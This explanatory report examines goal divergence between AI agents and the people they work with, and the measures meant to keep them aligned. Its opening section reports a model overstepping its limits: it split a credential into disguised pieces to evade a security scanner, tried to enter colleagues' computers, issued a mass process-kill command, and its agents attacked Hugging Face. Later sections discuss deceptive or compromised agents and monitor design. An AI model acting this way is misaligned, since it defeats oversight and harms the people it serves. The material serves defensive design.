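A second incident is harder to explain as a misunderstanding. The model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. When a scanner blocked it for using an access credential, it split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later so that the scanner would not recognise it. The model said in its comments to the user and in its recorded reasoning that it was doing this to get round the scanner. But the controls examined one action at a time, and each step could look acceptable on its own.

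OpenAI paused access and changed both the model and its supervision. It found that its models retained instructions less well during long tasks, and it trained this one to retain them better. In incidents that began with a forgotten instruction, the problem was closer to a fault than to the pursuit of a different goal. Forgetting does not explain the disguised credential, because the model had detected the block. The company also built new tests from the incidents, gave users a clearer view of long sessions and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work and prompt the user to review it.

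To check the changes, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. In one, the model tried without a good reason to enter computers assigned to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out.

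OpenAI then restored limited internal access with closer supervision than before, and several weeks later it reported no serious circumvention. The account does not give the number of sessions the monitor reviewed or how often it raised a false alarm. It also does not separate the effect of retraining from that of monitoring, so it is unclear how well the model would behave without monitoring. OpenAI also had an interest in presenting the episode as a success for its policy of gradual release.

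In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation of their hacking abilities. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. These events show that OpenAI had not solved the problem for its agents in general, though they do not show that the safeguards on the earlier model failed.

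### The drone that did not kill its operator

A widely repeated story about a simulated drone does not belong in this record. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was in charge of AI testing for the US Air Force, told a London conference that the drone earned points for destroying missile sites, and that when its operator forbade a strike, it killed him to stop him interfering. Hamilton said that after training penalised killing the operator, the drone destroyed the tower that carried the operator's orders.

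News outlets reported this as the result of a simulation. Hamilton then said that he had misspoken, that it was a thought experiment and that the Air Force had never run it. The Air Force also denied running such a simulation.

The story's reasoning is sound enough, and it matches the off-switch game's result for a robot that does not share the human's objective. But the story is a thought experiment that assumes the objective, the agent's abilities and the absence of other safeguards, so it is not evidence that any drone has behaved this way.

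### When people found out

People using deployed systems often learned of the divergence only after the damage, whereas the students who worked with a hostile trivia adviser saw the right answer after every round. The Lion Air pilots never learned that MCAS existed, and Lemkin discovered the divergence only after his data was gone. OpenAI quickly withdrew its model's upload to GitHub, but other participants in the benchmark had already seen the method and used it. The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July, according to the company's technical report of August 2026.

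Selection bias exaggerates this pattern, because when a user notices an agent going wrong and stops it in time, there is usually no accident and no report. The test pilot who took over from a slow taxiing system appears in the record only because researchers reviewed ordinary flights.

At Nagoya, the captain identified the unwanted mode within seconds, but this did not help him because he did not understand how to change it. Turning off the autopilots did not help either, because the stabiliser stayed where they had left it. Laboratory tasks seldom test recovery from effects that remain after the machine is turned off. The trivia adviser, for example, lost its influence as soon as a team stopped giving it points, and its earlier answers could not affect the next round.

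The field cases also suggest that higher stakes can make people more vigilant, but can also make them too busy to keep watch. Ribbit's pilots rehearsed each test in simulation and kept a hand near the switch during take-off. The Lion Air first officer was looking through a handbook and answering air traffic control while the stabiliser moved.

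## Design measures that keep goals aligned

The captain at Nagoya knew that his aircraft was in go-around mode but still could not land it. Knowing a machine's goal is of limited use to people who cannot change it, though people who don't know the goal may not realise that they need to change anything.

### Stating and sharing goals

Members of a team can tell each other their goals. If the convoy leader tells the agent that she has taken injured people aboard, it can stop planning for a cargo of flour. If the agent tells her that it is planning for the next ten deliveries, she can object before it picks a road. Stating goals is most useful when a goal changes during the task or when the two sides have different time horizons. It helps less when an agent has learned an unintended objective in training, because the agent and its designers may both be unable to state that objective correctly.

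Two studies seem to disagree about how much this helps. In *Let's Think Together!*, Schelble and colleagues had teams of three allocate scarce resources under time pressure in simulated emergencies. Some teams had one or two AI members and others had none. Shared understanding developed similarly in all the teams, and communication sped it up. Explicitly shared goals and messages about actions were particularly useful to the teams with AI members, although these teams trusted their AI teammates less.

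Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025), in *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, found no such benefit for performance. In their game, a human player walks to a numbered station, and a software "fetcher" must work out which one and bring the right tool there. Taking fewer steps gives a better score. Whenever the player steps away from a station, the fetcher multiplies that station's probability by 0.05 and rescales all the probabilities. It commits to a station once that station's probability passes 95%. If two stations start at 50% each, one step away from the second raises the first to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.025), or just over 95%, and the fetcher sets off.

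Some of the 279 participants could always see which stations the fetcher had not ruled out, some could see this by clicking a button, and the rest could not see it at all. The groups did not differ significantly in steps, time, satisfaction or workload. Amitai and colleagues conclude that sharing the fetcher's beliefs improved how people perceived the collaboration, but they base this on written comments, which ChatGPT sorted into themes and one of the researchers checked. Confusion about the fetcher appeared in the comments of 36% of participants who could not see its beliefs, while 49% of those who could always see them described deliberately trying to influence it. These comments may show that people understood the fetcher better, but they are weak evidence that people were happier working with it.

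Both results can be right because people lacked different information in the two tasks. The player in the fetcher game already knew the goal, and the fetcher's movements revealed much of what it believed. The display gave the fetcher no new information. In the emergency simulation, one member's priorities probably affected which resources were left for the others, so a teammate who learned those priorities could make a better choice. The evidence for a benefit is also less direct, because Schelble and colleagues varied the number of AI teammates rather than assigning some teams to share goals and others not to.

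Neither study gave the machine a goal that conflicted with the human's. Amitai and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which machines that communicated their intentions gained trust without improving performance. This could be a serious problem if goals diverge. A convoy agent that announced every mountain road before taking it might win the leader's trust while still putting speed ahead of her drivers' safety.

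### Who must see, foresee and change what

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and their colleagues developed a more detailed approach called coactive design. They ask designers to make a machine observable, predictable and directable. Teammates should be able to see the relevant parts of what it is doing, anticipate its next actions well enough to plan around them, and influence its behaviour. The machine should be able to observe, predict and influence its teammates in much the same way.

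Designers use interdependence analysis to find out where a team needs each of these. They break the task into steps, judge how well each member could do each step or help with it, and work out what the members would have to see, foresee and change to make that help possible. Here is a simplified analysis of the aircraft team photographing one target.

| Step | See | Foresee | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
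| **Choose a height** | The photographer sees the pilot's planned height and its reason | The pilot knows what height the picture will need | The photographer can raise the planned height |
| **Climb** | The photographer sees the true height | The photographer knows when the aircraft will be high enough | The navigator can relax the altitude limit |
| **Take the picture** | The pilot sees whether the camera has finished | The photographer knows how long the pilot will hold steady | The photographer can keep the aircraft over the target |
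| **Move on** | Everyone sees whether the picture is good | The navigator knows when the next leg will start | The photographer can send the aircraft back |

Suppose the pilot software has its hidden fuel penalty, and the photographer can see the planned height but can only request a higher one. The software can keep rejecting those requests. Designers doing the analysis would find this problem before anyone flew, because they would have nothing to write in the last cell of the first row. They might also notice that someone needs to be able to change the fuel penalty itself. Raising the height at each target would save the pictures, but the photographer would still have to contest the planned height on every leg.

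The National Academies committee wanted directability as well as transparency, with good reason. Transparency can show a person that a machine has the wrong goal, but it doesn't let her correct it. A convoy leader who can only watch the agent's priorities on a screen has to accept them or do without the agent. Directability without transparency is also dangerous. The first officer at Nagoya could push the nose down but had no clear warning that the autopilot was moving the stabiliser against him.

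Designers can use interdependence analysis to address several causes of divergence, including different information, changing goals and a badly specified objective, as long as they think to ask about them. The analysis takes time, and each new control gives a busy crew more to learn. Controls that make a machine easier to direct also make it easier for an attacker to misuse. If the photographer can change the fuel penalty in flight, so can an attacker who gets access to the photographer's console.

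### Who has the last word

Once several people and machines can direct one another, designers have to decide whose directions prevail. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) compared four ways of dividing decisions between a person and four simulated drones. Each of the 41 participants supervised the drones as they searched roads for soldiers. The participant had to make sure that every soldier was correctly labelled as friendly, enemy or neutral, then choose a road with no enemies for a convoy.

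| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What the drone did** | Found the target | Also suggested a label | Filled in the label and waited for approval | Labelled and confirmed the target itself |
| **Targets correctly identified** | 84% | 85% | 89% | 89% |
| **Workload score** | 61 | 61 | 54 | 53 |
| **Wrong road chosen, of 41** | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Consent and veto gave significantly better accuracy, lower workload and less stress than the other two arrangements, and did not differ significantly from each other. However, participants left more of the drones' labelling mistakes uncorrected under veto than under consent. Rebensky and colleagues suspect complacency and recommend human consent for identifying targets. In this task, consent took participants hardly any more effort than veto.

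Complacency is understandable when checking is optional. In each mission, two of the 24 labels were wrong. A participant who opened six at random would find at least one wrong label only 45% of the time, even if she recognised every mistake she saw. Under consent, she had to look at all 24, although in a mission longer than five minutes she might have started approving them without much thought.

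The drones in this experiment made scattered errors, so the result is hard to apply to goal divergence. A drone that favoured a particular road could label the two enemies on it as neutral and label everyone else correctly. Its accuracy would still be 22 out of 24, or 92%, but it would make a dangerous road look clear. To catch this, the participant would have to check the labels that most affected her decision.

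In this experiment, "veto" also meant correcting a label after the drone had confirmed it. Correcting a map label afterward is fine, but it may be too late to intervene once trucks have entered a flooded valley or an agent has deleted a database. The autonomy scale that Rebensky and colleagues used has a separate level at which the machine announces an action and gives the person a limited time to stop it. For irreversible actions, designers need to use this level or require the person's prior consent.

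A fixed human veto protects against most ways that goals can diverge, because the person can block an action without knowing why the agent's goal is wrong. The veto has a drawback when the person is slow or badly informed, which is the formal argument for letting a machine act without asking. Designers might therefore let the agent make routine decisions and allow a human veto only in defined emergencies, such as a landslide. This frees the person for other work, but someone has to declare the emergency. If the agent's own sensors determine whether there is one, the agent effectively controls the veto. An agent that accepts slightly too much danger on every trip might also never trigger an emergency, however much harm it did over a year.

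Negotiation makes more sense when both goals are legitimate. Suppose the agent represents a commander who needs the trucks back by nightfall, and the leader has injured people aboard. They could agree to take the safer valley road now and the faster mountain road on the way back, when the trucks are empty. Each would get what matters most, which neither would get from a moderately fast and moderately safe road both ways.

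Negotiators still need a rule for what happens when they fail to agree, and that rule gives one of them an advantage before they start talking. If the agent can take the mountain road by default, the leader has to offer it something to choose another option. If the trucks stay put until she approves a route, the agent has to make the offer. Hughes and Habli found no negotiation between humans and AI in the experiments they reviewed, so it is hard to say how people would use such an arrangement or how long it would take them.

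### When new information changes the goal

A plan the leader approved at eight may no longer serve her goal at nine. If the agent learns at 9:20 that the river will cover the valley road at ten, it should tell her what it has learned and where she can check it, which road it proposes instead, when she has to decide, and what it will do if she doesn't answer. Without the last two, she can't tell whether she has time to ask a question or whether her silence counts as approval.

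The agent should also say whether it has a new fact or is proposing a new goal. The flood forecast changes which road is safer, but it doesn't change how much weight the leader gives to safety, so the agent should keep using her weighting. If she takes injured people aboard and wants more weight on safety, she or her commander should make that change. The agent can then repeat the new goal back to her, as pilots do with instructions from air traffic control. On a long task it should do so more than once, since OpenAI found that its models retained instructions less well as tasks went on.

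How long it should wait for an answer depends on how useful the answer would be. Suppose the trucks are at the fork and the agent is 80% sure that the leader would want the mountain road. Taking it is worth +10 to her if the agent is right and -10 if it is wrong, and staying put is worth 0. By the same arithmetic as in the off-switch game, going ahead without an answer is worth 6 on average and an answer from a leader who never errs raises that to 8, so her answer adds 2. If q is the chance that she answers within ten minutes, the agent should wait ten minutes when

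2q > the cost of ten minutes' delay

If the chance of an answer is 60%, the machine should wait when the penalty for delay is less than 1.2. The penalty rises sharply as the water gets closer.

An agent that overvalues speed would overestimate the harm from delay and leave too soon. The leader should therefore set the waiting time and the fallback before the trip. A good fallback keeps both roads available for as long as possible, for example by parking the trucks on high ground near the fork. She may also have to accept that the agent will sometimes wait when it should have gone.

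People also need to know the machine's fallback procedures. In *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026) studied a Norwegian military course in which operators learned to manage up to three drones. The fallback procedures worked reliably when a drone lost its radio link or ran low on battery, but operators were still unsure which sensors the drones would prioritise and whether they would continue with a task.

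Frequent reports can overload or distract operators. Stensrud and colleagues found that alerts sometimes overwhelmed operators, who then missed information or reacted late. Amitai and colleagues mention an experiment in which people felt interrupted when a robot asked about their intentions, even though the questions did not measurably interfere with their work. An agent should therefore interrupt only when the information could change a decision, and log the rest.

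### Finding conflicts before deployment

Engineers can predict some conflicts and remove them before anyone uses the system. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards in a design. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* explains that the method covers unsafe interactions between components as well as component failures. The Nagoya crash involved such an interaction.

STPA describes a system as a set of controllers, which may be people or software. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) explains that each controller has a process model, meaning its beliefs about the thing it controls, and a control algorithm, which chooses an action based on those beliefs. This distinguishes a planner whose process model is wrong because its map is old from one whose control algorithm is wrong because it overvalues speed.

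Kip Johnson's *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination* (2017) adapts the method to systems in which several controllers depend on one another. His version, STPA-Coordination, adds guidance on how coordination can go wrong, including nine elements to examine, such as authority, communication, predictability and common understanding. The convoy can illustrate its four steps. Suppose both the leader and the agent can send routes to the drivers, and the agent's objective favours speed.

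The analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. In this case, the loss is injury to people in the trucks, and the hazard is a convoy split between two roads, which leaves nobody to help a truck that breaks down.

Next, they draw the control structure. The leader and the agent both send instructions to the drivers. The leader hears from the drivers by radio, while the agent receives satellite positions and weather forecasts. The leader and the agent can also message each other.

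The analysts then look for unsafe control actions, including actions that are safe alone but unsafe in combination. For example, the leader's instruction to take the valley road is safe if the agent sends the same route or nothing, but unsafe if the agent sends some of the drivers over the mountain.

Finally, they work out how each unsafe combination could arise and write a design constraint to prevent it.

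| How the convoy could split | Constraint |
|---|---|
| The agent does not know that injured people are aboard | The agent must confirm any change of passengers before it proposes a route |
| The agent knows, but its objective still favours speed | Software outside the agent blocks any route that the leader has not approved |
| Drivers do not know whose instruction takes priority | Drivers' screens mark the agent's routes as proposals |
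| The leader takes silence to mean "wait", and the agent takes it to mean "go" | Silence means keeping to the last approved route |

Only some of these problems are failures of communication. The drivers might hear both instructions perfectly and still split up. Pennington, Johnson and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML* that coordination and communication are different.

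The second constraint works even if nobody knows why the agent favours the mountain road. The reason might be a designer's mistake, an objective learned in training or an attacker, but the analysts only have to recognise that the route could be dangerous. This is an advantage of analysing actions before causes. However, someone still has to think of the dangerous action. Analysts who never imagined that an agent might post its results on GitHub would not write a constraint against it.

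Authority is harder to analyse when it shifts during a task. Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023), in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, point out that a person in current systems usually sets the goal, supervises the machine and steps in when necessary. In human teams, members also establish roles and change one another's authority as they work. If the convoy leader hands over to a deputy, the agent might keep following an order the deputy has cancelled. In the Norwegian drone course, operators sometimes couldn't tell whether a command was an order or a suggestion from a peer, particularly when switching roles, and this delayed their work.

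Several case studies show that the method produces detailed recommendations. Johnson applied it to introducing unmanned aircraft into military and civil flight operations and found hazards that the official analysis had not identified. *A Model-Based and System-Theoretic Approach* (Pennington, 2024) applied it to a human pilot flying with an AI wingman and derived 290 loss scenarios and causal factors, along with 83 design considerations. The modelling took 54 hours. *Safety-driven Concept Development using System Theoretic Process Analysis Extended for Coordination* (Matarazzo, 2025) found 139 design constraints in a single relationship between controllers of autonomous satellites.

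These numbers measure how much the method can find, but not how many accidents it would prevent. A long list may include trivial hazards, and engineers may struggle to satisfy 139 constraints at once. Johnson also invented the method and supervised both Pennington's and Matarazzo's theses, so much of this evidence comes from one group. Stensrud and colleagues conclude that the constraints and training they derived directly improved coordination, but they do not compare operators with and without these changes.

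### If the agent's reports cannot be believed

Most of these measures work better if the agent tells the truth. It is reasonable to assume honesty from a planner with an outdated goal, but a compromised agent may lie, and a learning system may have picked up misleading behaviour in training. In those cases, a measure's usefulness depends on how much of it works without relying on what the agent reports.

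| Measure | What depends on the agent's honesty | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| **Sharing goals** | Its statement of its own goal | People can still tell one another their goals |
| **Observability** | Any display that the agent supplies | Instruments and cameras that it cannot alter |
| **Consent and veto** | Its summary of the choice | Approval based on independent evidence, if the agent cannot bypass it |
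| **Renegotiation** | Its account of what has changed | Facts the leader can check elsewhere, and a fallback that runs outside the agent |
| **STPA-Coordination** | Constraints that the agent enforces on itself | Constraints that separate software or people enforce |

Rebensky and colleagues' consent arrangement would still partly work with deceptive drones, because participants could check the drones' labels against the photographs. But the drones took most of the photographs, so a deceptive drone could fly past an enemy without photographing it and leave nothing to review. Participants had some protection because they could watch live camera feeds and take their own pictures, but this meant more work for them.

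The researchers suggest that drones could rate their confidence in each label to help people decide which to review. This is sensible for honest drones, but a dishonest one would give its false labels high confidence. The participant would do better to check a random sample of labels, as well as every label on the road she was about to choose.

Independent evidence helps only if people look at it. Most teams in the Arizona State hijacking did not raise the alarm, even though their navigators knew where the enemy site was. A separate monitor that compared the aircraft's position with the planned route could have warned them, as long as the pilot could not switch it off.

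Engineers can also have a monitor intervene. Hobbs (2022) examined a neural-network autopilot that flies an unmanned wingman in formation with a human lead. A run-time assurance system monitors the autopilot and enforces collision avoidance and a geofence, a boundary that the aircraft may not cross. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method, helped to identify the safety constraints. The limits apply to the aircraft's movements, so they do not depend on the neural network's reported intent.

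Such limits exclude the worst outcomes but do not align the agent's goal. A wingman that prioritized saving fuel over its leader's safety could stay inside the geofence, avoid every collision and still hang back when the leader needed help. The limits also need accurate sensors, as MCAS did. Tight limits may stop a good agent from doing something useful, such as crossing the boundary to avoid a storm.

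### Language-model agents in work teams

AI agents in offices raise the same problems, but with less well-defined goals. *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on such teams, argues that aligning an agent with people's objectives is hard partly because people struggle to say what those objectives are. For example, a manager might ask an agent to shorten customers' wait for a reply, without thinking to add that the reply should answer their question.

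In their review, Lou and colleagues propose that teams build shared mental models and give each member, including the AI, a clear role with some flexibility to adapt. They also call for better ways to delegate work and resolve conflicts. They offer these as proposals for research and design and do not test them. They also define human-AI teaming in a way that assumes people and agents are working toward shared goals.

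They warn that AI can be too accommodating, or deceptive, possibly because it makes things up. An accommodating agent is a problem for goal sharing because it may agree with whatever goal the manager states and then work on something else. It may also give way too easily in a negotiation, so the manager never hears an objection she needed to know about. She would learn more about the agent's goals by giving it a few cases in which a fast reply conflicts with a good one and seeing which it chooses.

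Flexible roles also carry both benefits and risks. An agent that can take over a colleague's work when she is busy needs access to her files and accounts, so it can do more harm if its objective is wrong. Narrow permissions reduce that risk but require someone to approve each new task. Overman and Bayati's trained layer for deciding when to ask could reduce approvals, but only if the layer itself has compatible goals. OpenAI's 2026 monitor, which follows an agent's whole sequence of actions and can pause it, depends less on what the agent says about itself. It would suit an office where each step looks harmless on its own, but someone would have to review the pauses, and employees would have to accept that the monitor also records much of their work.

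## Noticing a breakdown and recovering from it

Suppose the convoy agent has planned good routes for a month, and then an attacker takes it over or an update changes its weights. The leader has to notice that the agent's objective has changed, limit the harm it can do and later decide whether to trust it again. If she mistakes the change for a fault, she may have a sensor replaced, see the agent restart normally and let it plan routes again while it still has the changed objective.

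### Training people to notice

In the Arizona State hijacking, only nine of 22 teams raised the alarm. The same researchers then tested whether training would help people deal with such failures, using 30 new teams, each with two participants and an experimenter posing as the software pilot (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021, *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*). Ten teams received each kind of training, which consisted of a slideshow and a 40-minute practice mission.

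In coordination training, the pilot sent or requested information after 20 seconds instead of the usual 60. The researchers hoped its teammates would pick up the habit. In calibration training, the researchers told participants that the agent was still in development, that it made mistakes and that they would need to be persistent with it. The pilot then responded late during practice, and a researcher prompted the participants to resend the message. The control teams learned only the basics.

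All the teams then flew five missions, with failures in the last four. Some were equipment failures, as when the photographer could no longer send messages to the pilot. Others were the agent's fault. It misunderstood its teammates in two missions, and in the last mission it flew towards an enemy site while reporting that it was on course.

| | Coordination training | Calibration training |
|---|---|---|
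| **Equipment failures overcome** | No detectable difference from control | No detectable difference from control |
| **Agent failures overcome** | More than control | No better than control |
| **Efficiency at targets** | Better than control | No significant difference from control |
| **Agreement with "I trusted the pilot" after the last mission** | No significant difference from control | Higher than both other groups |

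Johnson and colleagues had expected coordination training to help with equipment failures and calibration training to help with agent failures. They suggest that the equipment failures required people to find new routes for information, while prompt messages were enough for the agent failures. The finding needs replication, because they came up with this explanation after seeing the results and each kind of training was tested on only 30 agent failures.

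It is also unclear whether either kind of training helped with the hijacking, because the researchers analysed it together with the two misunderstandings. The remedies differ, since persistence helps with a confused pilot but wastes time with a hijacked one.

It is unclear whether the training calibrated trust. Teams with this training still trusted the pilot fairly well after it had flown towards the enemy and lied about it. Forgiving the pilot would make sense after a misunderstood message, but not after a hijacking. A longer questionnaire on ability, benevolence and integrity showed no significant difference between the groups, so the training may have changed people's general impression of the pilot without changing what they thought of its motives.

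Warning people that an agent makes mistakes also gives them an innocent explanation for whatever it does next. A better drill might teach navigators to repeat a waypoint once and then check the aircraft's heading. If the pilot acknowledges the right waypoint but flies somewhere else, the navigator should report it. Some of these reports would be about ordinary faults, but a false alarm does much less harm than the loss of an aircraft.

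### Reading brain signals

People may also fail to notice a breakdown because a misleading machine changes how confident they feel. The trivia teams in *Learning to Lie* learned to distrust their adviser only after it had done significant damage. In *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025) tested whether brain activity contains useful information that people's answers and stated confidence do not.

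Seventeen participants wore virtual-reality headsets and caps with 32 electrodes, and watched a landscape from a simulated drone. They had 2.5 seconds per object to decide whether it was a target. A coloured marker showed an AI's verdict, and the researchers had warned participants that it could be wrong. In half of the trials, dim light made the objects hard to see. The overall results imply that the AI was wrong in about one in six dim trials.

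When the cue was wrong, participants gave the right answer only 43.5% of the time. Even when they said they were very confident, they were right only about 58% of the time. A majority vote improves accuracy when people make different mistakes, but it did not help here because everyone had seen the same wrong cue and tended to make the same mistake.

The researchers trained a program on each participant's brain signals to estimate whether a decision was correct. They then combined the recordings into simulated teams. The results are for teams of eight in dim light when the AI was wrong.

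| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| **Majority vote** | 42.6% |
| **Votes weighted by stated confidence** | 54.4% |
| **Brain signals and stated confidence** | 63.2% |
| **Brain signals alone** | 68.3% |
| **Best individual** | 82.6% |

On dim trials where the AI's cue was wrong, brain signals did much better than voting, though a team that knew who its best member was would have done better still by following that person. Across all dim trials, brain signals alone reached 91.4% and a majority vote 89.4%, so the benefit came almost entirely from the minority of trials with a wrong cue.

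A follow-up, *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), suggests that using a slower but more accurate AI is a simpler measure. It compared an instant AI that was right 78% of the time with one that was right 90% of the time but took roughly another second or more to respond. When the AI was wrong, individuals were right in 50.2% of trials with the fast AI and 61.1% with the slow one. Without brain signals, simulated teams of eight reached 74.1% with the fast AI and 100% with the slow one. Adding brain signals raised the fast AI's teams to 81.8%.

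People may do better if they can form their own view before seeing the machine's. The comparison varied the AI's accuracy as well as speed, but higher accuracy should, if anything, have made people more inclined to follow it. The 100% figure is limited evidence, because an AI that errs in 10% of 150 trials gives only about 15 wrong cues.

These methods are far from ready for use in a convoy. A session took two and a half hours, and each program had to be trained on trials with known answers. The researchers did all the analysis afterwards, and the team members never worked together. The 24,310 simulated teams of eight were all drawn from the same 17 people, so the large number of simulated decisions is weak evidence of how other people would do. The two papers may also describe the same people, since their participants match in number, average age and sex.

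The method has a deeper limit when used to detect goal divergence. If it works, it does so because a person's brain has correctly registered an object that she then misreports. The convoy leader has never seen the other road, so there may be no correct perception to recover. Even a perfect reading would show only that the AI was wrong about an object, which could be due to a fault rather than a different goal.

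### Containing an agent that may be working against the team

If a leader suspects the agent, she doesn't need to know the cause before she limits what it can do. She can block its messages to the drivers, stop the trucks somewhere safe and plan the next leg herself. If she is wrong, she has lost some time. She should also check for lasting effects of the agent's actions. At Nagoya, the stabiliser stayed out of position after the crew turned the autopilots off. Similarly, drivers may still have the agent's last route on their screens, and the agent may have altered the map she needs to plan without it.

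A compromised agent that relays messages can also set people against one another. Suppose it tells the leader that a driver refuses to take the valley road, and tells the driver that the leader wants him on the mountain whatever the risk. Neither said so. She now thinks he is insubordinate, and he thinks she is reckless. If they stop talking, they will rely mainly on the agent for information about each other, which makes further lies easier.

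The agent could mislead the drivers without lying. It could pass on the leader's worries about a bridge to drivers who already want to turn back, and her deadline to those who want to continue. Each message would be accurate, but the drivers would get different ideas of what she wanted. Only someone who compared the messages would notice, and people have less reason to compare them when the agent is the quickest way to reach everyone.

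The leader and drivers need a radio channel that the agent cannot alter and a shared log of everything it tells each of them. The log should record when the agent sent each message, because an honest agent may tell two people different things if it receives new information in between. After the leader removes the agent, she and the drivers should go through the log together, or they will keep the false beliefs it gave them about one another. The case for a shared log is based on how messages travel in such teams, not on an experiment.

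*DASH* (Wan, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to identify a compromised team member and tests it only in simulation. A command centre gives a suspect vehicle, AI or human analyst a bait task whose answer it already knows. If the suspect fails, the centre reinstalls the vehicle's software, retrains the AI or replaces the analyst. At the highest attack rate, an undefended team completed fewer than 10% of its missions. The paper gives the defended team's success rate under heavy attack as about 80%, 70% and 60% in different places.

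The rule for choosing suspects has a weakness. Apart from a slow decay over time, a member's trust score is

(tasks on which it agreed with the others + 10) / (all its tasks + 10)

and the centre sets a bait task only when the score falls below 0.3. Ignoring the decay, a member that agreed on its first 100 tasks would have to disagree on the next 257 before facing one. Passing the test then resets its score to 1, so a compromised agent that recognised the bait would end up with the highest possible trust. Bait tasks at random times would catch agents with long good records sooner, but they would still have to look like ordinary work.

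### Repairing trust after a failure of competence

An agent that has let its team down can apologise, explain what happened, deny responsibility or promise to do better. Responses often combine several of these. In *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022) tested an apology that included an explanation, with 64 civilians in one study and 65 military participants in another.

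Participants watched videos of two searches of abandoned buildings, filmed from the searcher's point of view. A small drone scouted ahead and gave advice on each floor. On the second floor of each building, it reported that the way was clear, but the searcher then encountered a thief or a smoking bomb, neither of which did any harm. Half of the participants heard the drone attribute the mistake to a camera and apologize for putting them in danger, while the others heard nothing.

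| Average trust (1 to 6) | Civilians | Military |
|---|---|---|
| **Before the mistake** | 4.45 | 4.19 |
| **Just after it** | 2.73 | 2.71 |
| **At the end** | 3.29 | 3.43 |

Civilians' trust rose by 0.80 after an apology and by 0.34 without one. In the military study, the apology made no significant difference. Some soldiers explained that people in their line of work will say "I was wrong" but seldom "I am sorry". Military norms may explain the result, but an effect that is significant in one study but not the other is weak evidence that the two groups differ. Military participants' trust recovered slightly more on average than civilians'.

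For one of the two buildings, the drone also reported how certain it was, for example 70% certain that the floor was clear. Civilians then lost less trust when it was wrong. This is sensible, since a well-calibrated drone will be wrong three times in ten when it reports 70% certainty, so one mistake is weak evidence that it is broken. In the military study, participants trusted the drone more overall when it gave percentages, but the percentages did not significantly reduce the loss of trust after the mistake.

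The apology raised trust without any evidence that the drone had improved. Participants gave their final rating after the drone's next piece of advice but before they learned whether that advice was right. The drone had reported a problem with its camera, and nobody had said that the camera now worked. Kox and colleagues say that the goal should not be the highest possible trust. A promise to use a different camera would have given participants a better reason to trust the next piece of advice, especially if they could check that the drone had switched.

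### Repairing trust after a deliberate act

An apology for a deliberate act also confirms that the agent did it on purpose. A denial avoids that admission, but a guilty agent can deny the act too. Schelble, Lopez and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Ethical AI*, compared the two responses in 40 teams, each with two participants and an autonomous teammate. In each of three missions, the teammate did something ethical or unethical and then apologised or denied it. Unethical teammates lowered trust in themselves and in the team, but did not lower team scores. Neither apologies nor denials restored trust.

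Participants in the focus groups for *Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming* had also worked with an unethical teammate that apologised or denied its acts. They thought less of it, but could still trust it to do its tasks. This fits the distinction between performance-based and relation-based trust. It also suggests that an apology designed for a technical fault, such as a broken camera, might not work here because participants already believed the teammate was competent.

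The table compares all four responses. Its entry on explaining a deliberate act comes from the experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

| Response | After a failure of competence | After a deliberate act |
|---|---|---|
| **Apology** | Helped civilians when it came with an explanation; no clear effect on military participants | Did not restore trust after unethical acts |
| **Explanation** | Useful if it identifies a fault that someone can fix | Helped after disobedience, hurt after a lie |
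| **Denial** | Likely to backfire if a log shows the fault | Did not restore trust after unethical acts |
| **Promise** | Believable once someone has fixed the fault | Believable only if the objective or the agent's permissions have changed |

The entries for promises, for denying a fault and for only explaining a fault are inferences, because these experiments did not test those responses separately. The experiments also leave open whether trust recovers by itself, as it may have by the third mission of the experiment by Schelble, Lancaster and colleagues. *Understanding Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) identifies a significant gap in research on how people experience trust violations and repair. Interviews could show why trust recovers without repair, if it does.

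### When trust should stay low

Higher trust is a mistake if the agent still has the objective that caused the harm, yet researchers usually count a repair strategy as successful if trust goes up. In the example of two roads, after the agent had twice chosen the mountain, the leader was 90% sure that its goal differed. If it then apologises, she should still be 90% sure, because a divergent agent can apologise as easily as a well-meaning one. An apology that persuades her to let the agent choose the route again would put her drivers back in danger.

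Trust is worth repairing because distrust also harms a team. Any machine that people use for years will eventually fail, and a team that never forgives failures will lose a lot of useful help. Participants in the box-carrying game took twice as long to help a robot that had failed, which would have slowed the team even if somebody had since fixed the robot. This is a good reason to restore trust after a repair, but it isn't evidence that anyone has made the repair.

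To decide whether a goal has really changed, the leader should first ask what caused the divergence and whether anyone has removed the cause. If engineers find that the planner gave speed too much weight, they can change the weight and have someone else confirm that the new version is running, which is much better evidence than a promise from the agent.

| Cause | What should change before trust rises | Whether a replacement helps |
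|---|---|---|
| **Wrongly specified objective** | The objective in the running software | Only if it has a different objective |
| **Outdated goal** | The goal that the agent is planning for | Seldom necessary |
| **Duty to someone else** | The agreement with that party | Not if the new agent has the same duty |
| **Objective learned in training** | The training, followed by tests in new situations | Yes, if its training was different |
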